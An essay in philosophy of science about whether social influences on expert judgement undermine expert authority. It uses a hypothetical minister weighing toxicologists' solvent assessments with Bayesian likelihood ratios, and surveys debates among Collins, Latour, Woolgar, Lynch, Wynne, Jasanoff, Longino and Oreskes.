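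The sociologist Robert Merton proposed that science runs on norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Iseda replies that scientists have interests like everyone else and rarely suffer for acting on them. He suggests looking for the explanation in a peculiar way their interests combine, or in some mechanism that neutralises them, rather than in special virtue. Rivalry could be an example. A chemist who wants to embarrass a competitor has a selfish motive to repeat his experiment, but she will embarrass him only if the result fails to appear.

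His main case is that of the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Others failed to replicate the result, and by 1975 physicists agreed that something was wrong with Weber's experiment. Harry Collins, who interviewed participants, argued that the failures could not settle the matter by themselves. Physicists could not know whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. He found that physicists escaped it partly by relying on what he called non-scientific reasons, including an experimenter's skill, honesty, personality, nationality and reputation for running a large laboratory.

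Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had adequate scientific reasons to reject Weber's results. Weber had said the other groups failed because they processed their signals differently, but a few groups tried his method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted making an error in analysing his data. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and that reasonableness is itself a social category.

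Whether an outsider should defer to the physicists who rejected Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves depends on whether the causes of their rejection would have turned them against him even if he had been right. His nationality would have, if it counted against him at all. A reputation for careless work is different, because careful experimenters are right more often, so physicists who relied on reputation were using a rough guide to the truth. The failures to detect the waves with Weber's own method of processing data were the best guide, since they would have been surprising if the waves had been real. All three can be described as social reasons, so an outsider who knows only that social reasons influenced the verdict has almost no basis for deciding whether to accept it.

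### The solvent in numbers

The likelihood ratio measures what an outsider needs to know. It is how much more probable an expert endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the minister initially gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a certain solvent is a hazard. Her assessors then say that it is one. She thinks they would say so with probability 0.9 if the solvent were a hazard and 0.3 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hazard is now

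(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The committee now offers a selective critique, which discounts particular judgements for stated faults. It says that the inherited safety margin is so wide that the assessors also call most harmless solvents hazards, and that they do so with probability 0.8 rather than 0.3. This lowers the likelihood ratio to about 1.1 and the probability of a hazard to about 0.22, so the assessors' judgement is still some evidence of a hazard, but hardly enough to act on.

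A global critique discounts all expert judgement on social grounds. If the critique is right, experts were equally likely to endorse the claim whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the minister's probability returns to 0.2. It does not fall below 0.2, because the critique undermines the assessors' testimony but is not evidence that the solvent is safe.

Some social influences make an endorsement more convincing. Suppose the minister learns that manufacturers press her assessors to clear solvents, and that the assessors therefore call a real hazard a hazard with probability only 0.6, and call a harmless solvent a hazard with probability 0.1. They now raise the alarm less readily, but when they do, the ratio of these two probabilities is 6 and the probability that the solvent is a hazard is 0.6.

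| What the minister believes about the assessors | Endorsement if hazard | Endorsement if no hazard | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hazard after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their record is as she thought | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Their margin condemns most harmless solvents | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Manufacturers press them to clear solvents | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| No expert's verdict depends on the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |

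The minister may well be unsure whether the global critique is right. Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.1, whether or not the solvent is a hazard, and assumes that if the critique is right, the assessors would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 in either case. Their probability of endorsing it when there is no hazard is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of a hazard after they endorse it is about 0.38. With a credence of 0.5 in the critique, it is about 0.27. (The figure of 0.38 is lower than 0.41, the average of 0.43 and 0.2 weighted by her credence, because assessors who raise the alarm whether or not there is a hazard are more likely to have endorsed the claim, so their endorsement makes the critique slightly more probable.) A modest suspicion of all experts therefore reduces the assessors' authority only a little.

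Global critiques apply to experts' reassurances as well as their warnings, which people who use them against a particular warning often overlook. On the minister's original figures, a solvent that the assessors clear has a probability of about 0.03 of being a hazard. If no expert's verdict depends on the facts, that probability goes back up to 0.2. A minister who stopped listening to experts would have less reason to worry about the solvents they condemned, but much more reason to worry about the ones they cleared, which are probably already in use.

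### What the critique does to its authors

The committee can give its selective critique on its own authority. Suppose the minister initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to the margin having the fault the committee describes, and thinks a committee of this kind is three times as likely to report such a fault where it exists as where it does not. When the committee reports it, her probability for the fault rises to 0.5. Her probability that the solvent is a hazard, given what the assessors said, falls from about 0.35 to about 0.29. She has discounted one group of experts because she trusted another, which is not paradoxical.

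She cannot do the same with a global critique. If no expert body's word is evidence, neither is the committee's. The committee would have said the same thing whatever the truth about experts, so its word gives her no reason to accept the critique. She might at first trust the committee as she trusts other experts and be persuaded a little. But the more she is inclined to accept the critique, the less she can treat the committee's word as a reason for it.

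Fumerton faces a version of this problem in his chapter of Feldman and Warfield (2010), *Disagreement*, a collection on how people should respond when others disagree with them. He argues that a philosopher can discount an able colleague's disagreement because philosophers in general are unreliable on the question. He admits that this raises a further problem, since the philosopher making this argument is presumably unreliable too.

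A global critique may still be true. Perhaps every expert body would endorse whatever it endorses regardless of the facts. If so, the critics happen to be right, but they have given no one a reason to take their word for it. The chief assessor would make the same mistake as Bloor's opponents if he inferred that his own assessments were sound because the committee's critique undermined itself.

The minister can also inspect the committee's arguments without trusting the committee. If it publishes a list of the solvents that the assessors condemned and what later happened to the workers who used them, anybody can count the entries. She still has to trust that the committee copied the files correctly, but she can send a clerk to check a sample. This works less well for arguments that take years of training to follow, which are the ones a minister most needs experts for.

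The committee can also argue from standards that the assessors accept and the committee does not. Suppose the assessors reject any study in which the pathologist knew which rats had received the solvent. The committee can point out that the assessors know each manufacturer's name when they apply the margin, so by their own rule they should distrust the result. This argument does not require the committee to accept the rule or the minister to trust the committee.

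An argument of this form has limits when it targets all expertise. If the assessors' standards really implied that no expert is reliable, the assessors would have to give up either one of those standards or their confidence in toxicology. They would be wise to give up the standard if it were the less certain of the two. The argument would show that their views conflict, but not which view is wrong.

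### May a rule exempt itself?

A defender of the global critique might exempt the people who put it forward by saying that no expert's word is evidence, except on the question of whether experts' words are evidence. Although this looks like cheating, Elga (2007) defends a rule with the same kind of exemption in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, and his reasons show when such an exemption is allowed.

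Elga discusses conciliatory views, on which people should move some way towards the opinion of a respected adviser who disagrees with them. He argues that an opinion should move people only so far as it is independent of the opinions they have already taken into account. This answers the objection that a conciliatory person has to give in completely to a stubborn friend, by moving a little each time the friend repeats himself. If people know that a friend is stubborn, his second refusal to change his mind gives them no new information. The same is true when a second member of a group agrees with the first, if its members always agree.

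The objection Elga accepts begins when a respected adviser rejects the conciliatory view itself, so that the view requires its holder to move away from it. Elga argues that such advice is incoherent. If *Consumer Reports* recommends toaster X but also tells its readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends only toaster Y, they cannot take both pieces of advice. The same problem applies to any basic method of forming beliefs. If a method specifies how to respond to every course of experience, but also requires switching to a different method after seeing lightning, it will sometimes recommend two incompatible responses to the same experience.

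Elga proposes being conciliatory about everything except disagreement itself. He thinks this exception is not arbitrary, because giving consistent advice requires it. If a reader complains that *Consumer Reports* holds toasters to strict standards but ranks itself first every year, the editors can answer that by recommending toaster X, they already claim that contrary recommendations are worse.

The exemption does seem to keep the rule consistent, but it gives no reason to adopt the rule. To be consistent, a magazine that tested nothing and chose toasters by lot would also have to rank itself first, and its ranking wouldn't help a reader find a good toaster.

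Elga's exemption also covers much less than the global critic needs. He restricts it to *fundamental* methods, meaning methods whose use no other method governs or evaluates. Even his own view may not be fundamental in this sense, since he argues for it at length. The claim that social causes make all expert judgement unreliable certainly isn't, because it is an empirical claim about toxicologists, sociologists and other people. Whoever makes it has to support it with files, interviews and counts, which other methods evaluate. The committee therefore cannot exempt itself by appealing, as Elga does, to the need for consistency.

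A minister could adopt "never believe anything because an expert says it" as a basic rule without contradicting herself, as long as she did not adopt it on an expert's word. But she would have to do without experts entirely, including the committee.

The committee cannot mean its critique to be global, because it proposes a second group of assessors. If no expert's word is evidence, a second group is a waste of money, however independent it is. On the minister's original figures, if two groups judge independently and both call the solvent a hazard, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 = 9 and the probability of a hazard rises from 0.43 to about 0.69. If the second group always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 0.43, which is why the committee wants outsiders.

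### What a selective critique has to show

To escape the objection, the committee must identify a social cause, say which judgements it affected, and show that it made the assessors more likely to endorse a hazard that did not exist or to miss one that did. The fact that the assessors inherited their margin does not establish either effect, since their predecessors may have chosen it for a good reason that nobody wrote down.

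The committee could check past cases in which other evidence later revealed the truth. Suppose factory health records eventually showed forty solvents to be harmless, and the assessors had called thirty-two of them hazards. Their false-alarm rate would be 0.8, and the minister should discount their warnings accordingly. If they had called only twelve of them hazards, the rate would be 0.3, as she had already assumed. The story about the inherited margin would still be true and embarrassing, but it would give her no reason to change her mind about the solvent. With only forty cases, the estimated rate could be off by a good deal, and the solvents with good health records may not be typical of the rest.

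This kind of check depends on other experts. To say that the assessors were wrong, the committee has to rely on the doctors who examined the factory workers and the statisticians who compared those workers with other people. A selective critic therefore needs some expert judgement to be sound. A critic who also discredits the doctors, because they too have habits, can no longer show that the assessors made mistakes.

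The same test applies to the committee. The chief assessor can turn his jibe that careers in STS depend on finding fault with experts into a selective critique of the committee. If such committees report a fault with probability 0.9 whether or not there is one, the likelihood ratio for their reports is 1 and the minister should ignore them. To show that they do, the assessor would have to find ministries whose procedures were sound on independent evidence and check what STS researchers had said about them. Until then, he has only identified a social cause that might distort the committee's findings, which is the same kind of case the committee had against him before it counted the solvents.

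## Should the sociology of science apply to itself?

Premise (3) of the self-undermining objection, that social processes also settle sociological findings about science, has some support from inside the field. In 1995 Shapin, a sociologist of science, described journals and academic publishers seeking contributions so actively that "demand outstrips quality supply". A toxicologist who heard this about a rival's journal would probably trust the journal less. Sociologists have responded to the premise by exempting certain subjects or people, welcoming its consequences, separating the study of society from the study of nature, or denying that much follows from it. Each response would lead an advisory committee to write something different.

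### Mannheim's exemptions

Max Scheler, one of the founders of the sociology of knowledge, thought that social interests influence which objects people study, but not the content or validity of what they find. On this view, a ministry's interests could explain why anyone tested a solvent, but not what the test found. Karl Mannheim went further and held that a person's social position can enter into the content of what he asserts about politics, history or society. He made an exception for the content of mathematics and the natural sciences, because a statement such as 2 × 2 = 4 gives no clue to who formulated it, or when or where.

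Bloor wrote that Mannheim's "nerve failed him" when he reached these subjects, and presented the strong programme as the braver alternative. Markus Seidel, in his chapter of the volume by Schantz and Seidel, thinks this misreads Mannheim, whose test was whether a science had *as a matter of fact* developed free of such influences. Mannheim exempted the content of the natural sciences because he believed their history showed a steady accumulation of results. He still studied their social background, and traced the demand that truth be the same for everyone partly to democratic ideals. He also applied his method to himself, calling his own sharp division between the natural sciences and the humanities a product of its time.

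Seidel has good textual evidence for this reading, and it makes the exemption a historical claim that could turn out false. Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions is a strong reason to doubt steady accumulation. Mannheim also conceded that a thinker's social position might be present in a statement without our seeing it. The ministry's safety margin, for example, appears on the form as a bare number, and nobody could tell from the number that the assessors had inherited it.

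Even if the exemption were sound, it would cover the chief assessor's toxicology but not the committee's sociology. Mannheim had a different argument for people like himself. He thought that intellectuals, whom he called relatively unattached, come from many social classes and meet conflicting outlooks in their education, so they can combine partial views better than party members can. The usual objection is that intellectuals are a group too, with an interest in having governments listen to them. Mannheim's argument gives the ministry a reason to put a factory doctor and a trade unionist on the committee with the sociologists, since their blind spots probably differ, but it gives the minister no reason to defer to sociologists in particular.

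### Woolgar, Ashmore and "you too"

Latour, in *The Politics of Explanation*, repeats the common charge that relativist sociologists are sawing off the branch on which they sit. His chapter appeared in Woolgar's collection *Knowledge and Reflexivity* (1988), whose contributors mostly wanted to apply relativism to their own work and see what happened. Steve Woolgar and Malcolm Ashmore, who introduced the collection, thought the strong programme had stopped too early. Barnes and Bloor wrote about the social *causes* of belief but treated their own findings as plain facts. Bouzanis (2017), in *For reflexivity as an epistemic criterion of ontological coherence*, describes Woolgar and Ashmore as wanting to remove this leftover realism.

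The sociologist's claim to a better view troubled the reflexivists. Gunnarsdóttir and van Dijk, in *Disciplinarity and value commitment*, explain how a sociologist can claim such a view without arguing for it. She treats the laboratory as a foreign culture, describes how its members produce their facts, and thereby places her own way of producing facts a level above theirs. A frank appendix about her fieldwork does not remove the difference in level, because it only aims to make her report more accurate. The reflexivists tried to keep reminding readers that somebody had constructed the text they were reading. Several chapters of Woolgar's collection come with a short "Reflexion" on the chapter itself, and Michael Mulkay contributed a "self-exemplifying text".

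Ashmore's *The Reflexive Thesis* (1989) includes a study of "you too" (*tu quoque*) arguments. A sociologist says that scientific claims depend on social circumstances, and a critic answers that hers does too. The critic expects her to withdraw the claim or exempt herself, but Ashmore recommends doing neither. As Bouzanis reconstructs him, he grants that the argument makes the sociologist's position unstable, but takes the instability to show that relativism is general, so that the argument preserves relativism. Ashmore wanted sociologists to go on theorising while keeping their theories in suspension.

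This position accepts premise (3) in full, and it is consistent as long as the sociologist never claims that her account is more secure than a chemist's. The main objection is that it starts a regress, because anyone who exposes a text's hidden assumptions relies on further assumptions that someone else can expose. If this process stops, the sociologist has a foundation after all, and if it never stops, she has trouble saying anything definite. An academic can tolerate this because nobody requires her to finish, but it is a more serious problem for a committee with a deadline.

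If the committee followed each finding with a reminder that the finding was constructed, the minister would not learn which findings to rely on, because every one would carry the same warning. Warnings that differed between findings would help her. The committee could say that it attended twelve meetings out of forty, that the ministry chose the twelve, and that two of its members had criticised safety margins in print before they were appointed. Woolgar might dismiss this as the frank appendix again, but the minister needs it to decide how far to trust the report.

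Woolgar engaged with practical people. Mikami, who interviewed him about his career, reports that he made room for reflexive thought in places where simple deterministic talk could have dominated. Woolgar told Mikami that how and to whom one sells criticism deserves as much attention as the criticism itself. This seems sensible advice about getting a hearing, but the audience would still want to know whether the criticism was right.

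Gunnarsdóttir and van Dijk applied the reflexive programme to a European project in which several groups assessed new technologies, among them wearable health sensors, care robots and laboratory-grown meat. They warn against sociologists' habit of explaining practitioners' work by a social dimension that the practitioners supposedly cannot see. Such explanations can insult practitioners and contribute little to their work. They quote the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who held that no comparison is legitimate unless each party can present its own version of what the comparison is about. They argue for this approach but do not measure whether it improved any assessment. Still, the committee could easily print the chief assessor's own account of the margin, since he might remember a reason for it.

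### Epistemological chicken

In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) accused their colleagues of competing over doubt, with each school winning by doubting something the previous one took for granted. They compared this to the game of chicken, in which children run across a road in front of cars and the last to cross wins. To end the competition, they proposed that scientists in the laboratory treat nature as real, since that gets the work done, and that sociologists treat society as real but suspend belief about nature while they explain what scientists believe.

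Collins had been moving this way for some time. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he said that in 1980 he gave up the "joyful iconoclasm" of the 1960s and came to see relativism as a matter of method. He has called his programme "empirical relativist". Iseda thinks "sociological foundationalist" would be a better name, because the programme rests on social facts that it does not question.

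Collins and Yearley thought that Woolgar's reflexivity was unproductive. They had a different complaint about Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who wrote about things as participants in social life. Callon had described scallops in a French bay as parties whose cooperation marine biologists needed, and Latour had written similarly about automatic door closers. Collins and Yearley asked who could say what the scallops had done. Presumably only the biologists could, so a sociologist who included scallops in her explanation would hand authority back to the scientists she was studying.

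Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answered that their own approach was the only way out of a quandary Collins and Yearley had created for themselves. They proposed to study how people come to sort the world into nature and society, rather than explain either by the other. Woolgar, replying in the same collection (*Science as Practice and Culture*, edited by Andrew Pickering), objected to being given a position in a contest, because he regarded reflexivity as a continuing enquiry and did not want to outdo anyone in scepticism.

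The replies leave Collins and Yearley with an awkward question. Why should the committee's field notes count as evidence of facts while the chief assessor's liver slides count only as material for sociology? Their best answer is that this is a division of labour, with no claim that people know society better than nature. That answer keeps the method consistent, but the committee cannot use the method to identify a false alarm, because it sets aside the facts about solvents. For those facts, the committee has to step outside the method and rely on the factory doctors.

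Collins and Yearley allow sociologists to step outside it in this way, so the committee could write its report in two parts. The first would describe the assessors' habits on the committee's own authority. The second would rely on named doctors and statisticians to say which assessments were mistaken. This is probably the most useful of the sociologists' responses for someone who has to give advice at short notice. The minister would also know where to send her questions.

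The method can still alienate the people it studies. The chemist Jay Labinger complained in *Science as Culture* that practising scientists took almost no part in such research. He thought that if sociologists also hope to influence how scientists work, scientists might reasonably ask whether an approach that makes their interests irrelevant is wise.

### Lynch's case against reflexivity

Michael Lynch's *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000) made the subject much less dramatic. Lynch's background is in ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel's study of the ordinary methods people use to make sense of what they are doing. For Garfinkel, every account of a situation is reflexive because it both depends on the situation and helps make it what it is, and he called this kind of reflexivity uninteresting. For example, when an assessor says "the usual margin",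 she relies on her colleagues to know the practice and also keeps the practice going.

Lynch argues that if everyone is reflexive all the time, nobody gains a better view of the world by announcing their reflexivity. Trying to be reflexive brings a sociologist no closer to the truth than trying to be objective does. He does not see reflexivity as a threat either, because a sociologist who deconstructs a chemist's claim has produced another claim, which is in principle no more and no less problematic than the chemist's. Lynch therefore does not object to premise (3), but he rejects the assumption behind premise (2) that showing how people constructed a claim is enough to discredit it.

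Bouzanis replies that Lynch conflates two things. One is self-reflection, a capacity people have, and Lynch is right that there is nothing special about it. The other is the way general theories about people also apply to the theorist. A theory that left people unable to examine their own assumptions would be contradicted by its author, who examined hers in order to write it. Bouzanis proposes, as a test for any general theory about people, that it must allow for this kind of self-examination.

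The test matters to the committee, which might explain the margin by saying that assessors cannot notice their own habits. But the committee's members presumably noticed some of their own habits while writing the report. If so, assessors can too, and a seminar on where the margin came from might achieve as much as a second group of outside assessors, for much less money.

Olga Stolyarova (2023), in *Who Studies Science and Technology Studies?*, is more pessimistic about self-study. She argues that whoever explains something needs a position outside it, and that the critics within STS reached such a position only by becoming speculative philosophers. In her view, facts never determine the hypothesis that explains them, so the explainer has to go beyond the facts. But toxicologists do this too, and they then test their hypotheses. Someone can also be outside STS without being outside every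 field, so the ministry could hire a historian to study the committee.

An adviser who agreed with Lynch would leave out the philosophical preface and defend each finding when somebody challenged it. The minister would still need a way to tell well-constructed claims from badly constructed ones, which Lynch's argument does not provide.

### Latour's second thoughts

In the 2004 essay *Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?*, Latour worried that his work might have helped others to fool the public about a question that scientists had settled. He discussed a memo by Frank Luntz, a US Republican strategist, which advised the party to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate about global warming. Latour recalled that he too had spent years showing a lack of certainty in the making of facts, though not to fool the public.

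He also thought that critics had been inconsistent. They explained away beliefs they disliked as projections or as effects of social forces, but never did the same to what they cherished or to the sciences they used in their explanations. He proposed getting closer to facts by studying everything needed to sustain them. His tone here is very different from that of his remarks about Ramses II, but he still thought that facts take work.

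The memo is weak evidence that critique caused the trouble. An American tobacco company described doubt as its product in an internal document of 1969, before the strong programme existed, so political strategists did not need to learn the technique from sociologists. Luntz's advice also works best on people who expect science to be certain, because only they will treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Sociologists of science had spent decades arguing against that expectation. Someone who understood their work would know that the science behind vaccines and aircraft is also uncertain, and would ask how uncertain the climate findings were by comparison.

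A weaker form of Latour's worry still applies. Many readers remember only that experts disagreed, or that a committee found social influences on science. It is easy to skip the further step of showing that the influence made a particular judgement unreliable, and people with a product to sell have a motive to skip it.

### The exchange about post-truth

The worry returned after the American election and the British referendum of 2016, when journalists began writing about "post-truth" politics. Sergio Sismondo, the editor of *Social Studies of Science*, defended the field in the journal in 2017. He denied that opening science to more participants means devaluing knowledge. Making knowledge takes equipment, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking results, and a Twitter account alone provides none of these. When STS researchers say that science could have been otherwise, they rarely mean that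 it could *easily* have been otherwise.

Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Martin Weinel replied in the same journal that this let the field off too lightly. Whatever its members had intended, they had treated true and false beliefs symmetrically and blurred the line between experts and the public, and both help people who want to dismiss experts. They thought that STS should admit the connection, keep its findings and explain why expertise still deserves special weight. *Sociologists are too sceptical of science…* (Dacey, 2009) is a satirical digest of an earlier paper in which Collins made the complaint in the title.

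Lynch questioned the connection, since symmetry is a way of studying controversies and does not require anyone to give both sides equal credence. Sheila Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet objected to the word "post-truth" because it suggests an earlier age in which politics was based on agreed facts. They argued that disputes about public facts have always been disputes about values too, such as whose experience counts. To restore truth to its place in democracy, they wanted governments to explain who produced the facts they rely on, what concerns prompted that work, and what opportunity there was for debate.

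Nobody in the exchange showed that politicians got their arguments from STS, and the tobacco case makes it unlikely that they needed to. Lynch seems right about symmetry on the logical question, though sociologists who also defended epistemological relativism are more open to criticism. Collins, Evans and Weinel make a stronger case about what the field failed to do. Its members had published a great deal on how experts' claims fail and much less on when people should believe experts, so they had little to say when somebody attacked experts in bad faith.

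Jasanoff and Simmet's proposal is useful in ordinary cases, but it gives no guidance for a minister who has explained where the facts came from and finds that a large part of the public still rejects them. She could reopen the question, or act on the best assessment and accept the political damage. The choice depends on how good the assessment is as well as on how people feel about it.

If the committee reports only that institutional habits influence the ministry's assessments, the manufacturer of a condemned solvent will quote that finding in a press release. To guard against this misuse, the committee should print the results of its check against the factory health records on the same page, with a reminder that discrediting a warning about a solvent does not show that the solvent is safe. The manufacturer may still quote the report selectively, but a journalist who looks it up will find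 the correction next to the quoted finding.

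## What can give advice authority if science is a social activity?

Collins, Evans and Weinel wanted STS to explain why expertise still deserves special weight. Collins and Evans, who had been working on an explanation since 2002, base the authority of experts on skill. The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian Naomi Oreskes base it on the criticism that scientists give one another, and Sheila Jasanoff bases it on procedures that make advisers answer to the public. All of them accept that social processes help settle what scientists believe but deny premise (2) of the self-undermining objection, that claims settled in this way merit no deference.

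### Skill

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, ask why anyone should especially value scientists' advice if it is no longer clear that scientists have special access to the truth. They divide the history of their field into waves, which they admit is a simplification. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social analysts tried to explain the success of science, and people with scientific training could speak with authority in their own field and often in others. In the second, from the early 1970s, constructivists showed that experiments and observations do not settle scientific debates by themselves. Collins and Evans think this solved the "problem of legitimacy" by showing that governments should listen to more people than the certified experts. But it also created a "problem of extension", because nobody could say how far to widen that group.

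Many constructivists treated "expert" as a label that institutions give people. Collins and Evans object that this does not help politicians. Historians can say who the real experts were once a dispute is over, but politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so a minister has to choose her advisers while the dispute is still going on. Collins and Evans therefore propose to treat expertise as a real skill that people acquire through experience in a specialism, with or without a certificate.

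Collins and Evans begin with sociologists like themselves. A sociologist who starts studying gravitational-wave physics has no expertise in it. By spending time with physicists, she may acquire *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse their work. She will probably never have *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the physics. Collins and Evans add that sociologists work hard to reach the interactional level, which would be odd if those sociologists really thought expertise was only a label.

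Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over the hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on that land and had long experience of farming near the nuclear plant at Windscale-Sellafield. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise to understand what the farmers knew, but did not have to give up their own expertise. Failing that, a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself could have put the farmers' case in terms the scientists recognised.

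The same reasoning takes authority away from scientists who speak outside their own specialism. Collins and Evans count them as ordinary citizens, so a famous physicist who writes to the minister about solvents deserves no more attention than anyone else who writes. Jasanoff similarly said on Social Science Bites that a qualification marks out both what a person knows and what she does not.

On this account, the STS committee has contributory expertise in sociology and, after a year of meetings, perhaps interactional expertise in toxicology. It can describe how the assessors reach their conclusions, but it cannot overrule them on liver toxicity. In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans proposed a body of natural and social scientists called the Owls. It would tell governments how strongly the relevant experts agree, but would not recommend a policy. The committee could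 do this for the ministry. It could also look for overlooked experts, such as the foremen who have handled the solvent for twenty years and know when the ventilation fails.

But a skill is not always a guide to the truth. Drawing up an astrological chart takes practice, and experienced astrologers can tell when someone has done it badly. Collins and Evans exclude astrologers from technical advice, but they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose between fields. Their best suggestion is that the farmers' knowledge was continuous with that of radiation ecologists, whereas an astrologer's is not, but this describes the exclusion more than it justifies it.

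A better reason may be that skill deserves deference where practice exposes mistakes. Farmers who misjudged where their sheep grazed would soon have lost some of them. An astrologer, however skilled, is as likely to make a prediction when it is false as when it is true, so her predictions have a likelihood ratio of 1. The ministry's assessors are somewhere in between. They rarely learn what happened to the workers after a verdict, so their long experience may have taught them more about writing assessments than about hazards.

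In later work, Collins and Evans defend scientific values as a choice. They had already written in 2002 that they could do no better than describe the kind of society they like, one in which experienced specialists judge what counts as true in their specialism. An abstract in Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* describes science as a form of life with its own social rules and recommends keeping older ideals, such as Popper's criteria for science and Merton's norms, as aspirations. Collins and his colleagues call this position "elective modernism", because people choose it without proof that it is right. In *Populism and science*, Collins and Evans add the political argument that independent experts, like independent judges, are one of democracy's checks and balances, and that citizens should value them even when they hinder policies those citizens like.

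The position meets its own standard, since it gives sociology no firmer foundation than physics. But it gives people who would choose a different kind of society no reason to accept scientists' advice. A minister could also admire scientists' honesty and openness to refutation without knowing whether they are right about solvents.

### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne and Jasanoff both objected to the Third Wave in 2003, in the journal that had published it. *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008) restates the argument of Wynne's earlier comment, *Seasick on the Third Wave?*. Wynne says he wants to know who decides what an issue is about, and never meant to argue about how much lay people know. When officials call genetically modified (GM) crops a "risk issue", they assume that the public cares only about risk, so they have to attribute public opposition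 to ignorance or rejection of the science. But the residents beside the factory might accept every figure the toxicologist gives them and still ask whether the manufacturer needs the solvent, or would admit to a leak. Wynne readily grants that scientists know more about the technical questions they trained in, but he claims that every citizen is qualified to help decide which questions matter.

Jasanoff objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that people acquire and use expertise within particular political cultures, so an analyst cannot identify the relevant experts by their skill alone. Some evidence supports her. In *Strife of Brian*, an interview by Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), Wynne describes studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which regulators in different countries reached different decisions from the same research on a chemical. American and British committees, for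 example, usually assumed different standard scenarios. An expert on how pesticide spray drifts matters a great deal if a committee assumes an open field, but hardly at all if it assumes a sealed greenhouse.

In *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, Collins and Evans (2003) answer their critics and keep the separation between technical and political questions. They are content for political institutions to choose the question, but they want a rule for who should answer it. Wynne thinks this avoids the problem, because many public concerns are about science itself, such as the tendency to exaggerate what science can predict and control. He does not see how these concerns could be handed to another institution.

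Collins and Evans seem right that some technical questions remain once the political ones are set aside. Whether the solvent damages livers at a given dose does not depend on who is asking. Wynne also seems right that technical work can contain unnoticed political choices. The safety margin looks like a toxicological finding, but it partly reflects how much caution somebody once wanted. A rule for choosing experts does not help the minister with a choice like this if nobody has noticed it.

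Wynne's fieldwork also shows how hard it can be to learn what local experts think. One farmer said he was torn over whether Sellafield was partly to blame for the contamination. His brother and some of his neighbours worked there, while farming friends further away blamed the plant but were careful about saying so locally. An official who raised the matter at a public meeting might have taken their silence for agreement. The farmer's loyalties also gave him reasons to believe either answer, regardless of where the contamination came from. His word would therefore be weak evidence about its source, though excellent evidence about where his sheep grazed, so the minister has to judge expertise claim by claim.

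### Criticism among scientists

Collins and Evans choose to value openness to refutation. A minister would have a better reason to defer to scientists if that openness also made them less likely to be wrong, and Longino explains how it might. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she accepts that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and that scientists often fail to notice the assumptions they share. She concludes that scientists need critics who do not share those assumptions. She treats objectivity as a property of communities, which are more or less objective depending on how they treat criticism.

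She sets four conditions. A community needs public *venues* for criticism, which the ministry lacks if it keeps its assessments confidential. It needs *uptake*, meaning that beliefs change in response to good criticism, so collecting comments that nobody reads is not enough. Critics and the people they criticise need some *shared standards*, or they will fail to address each other's arguments. And the community has to practise *tempered equality of intellectual authority*, which means that people may differ in how much they know, but rank must not decide whose arguments are heard.

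Oreskes defends a similar view in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which she wrote with public questions such as vaccines and climate change in mind. She bases trust in science on the way communities of specialists examine a claim from many angles before they reach a consensus, because she finds no single scientific method that could justify that trust. She thinks that diverse communities do this better. Among the cases she considers in which scientists went wrong is the American physician Edward Clarke's 1873 argument that higher education would damage women's capacity to have children. The profession that took him seriously contained very few women, and one of them, Mary Putnam Jacobi, criticized his argument.

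The obvious objection is that a well-organised community can still err. American geologists debated Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in journals and at meetings in the 1920s, and most of them rejected it. Geologists as a whole did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. Oreskes, who has written a history of this episode, points out that geologists elsewhere were more receptive, so the world's geologists had no consensus against drift. This reply is fair, but it is much easier to make now than in 1930, because once an error is known, one can nearly always find a perspective that the community neglected.

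To use Longino's account, the minister needs signs she can check before the truth comes out. She can ask who tried to refute the assessment, whether they had different training and funders from the assessors, and what the assessors changed as a result. Good answers make an endorsement stronger evidence, though not proof. Suppose, on the minister's original figures, that critics catch two-thirds of the assessors' false alarms and leave their correct warnings alone. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement then rises from 3 to 9, the same as if a second, independent group had also called the solvent a hazard. Critics who adopted the assessors' safety margin would probably miss the errors it causes and add very little.

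Following Barnes and Bloor, Wynne argues that research science is self-critical because it has many specialisms, people move between them, and competition is fierce. An assessment office may have none of these features if the same few people, with similar training, work there for decades without rivals. So even if research toxicologists deserve deference, an office that employs toxicologists does not necessarily deserve it. This is a better argument for a second group of assessors than the committee's original complaint about habits.

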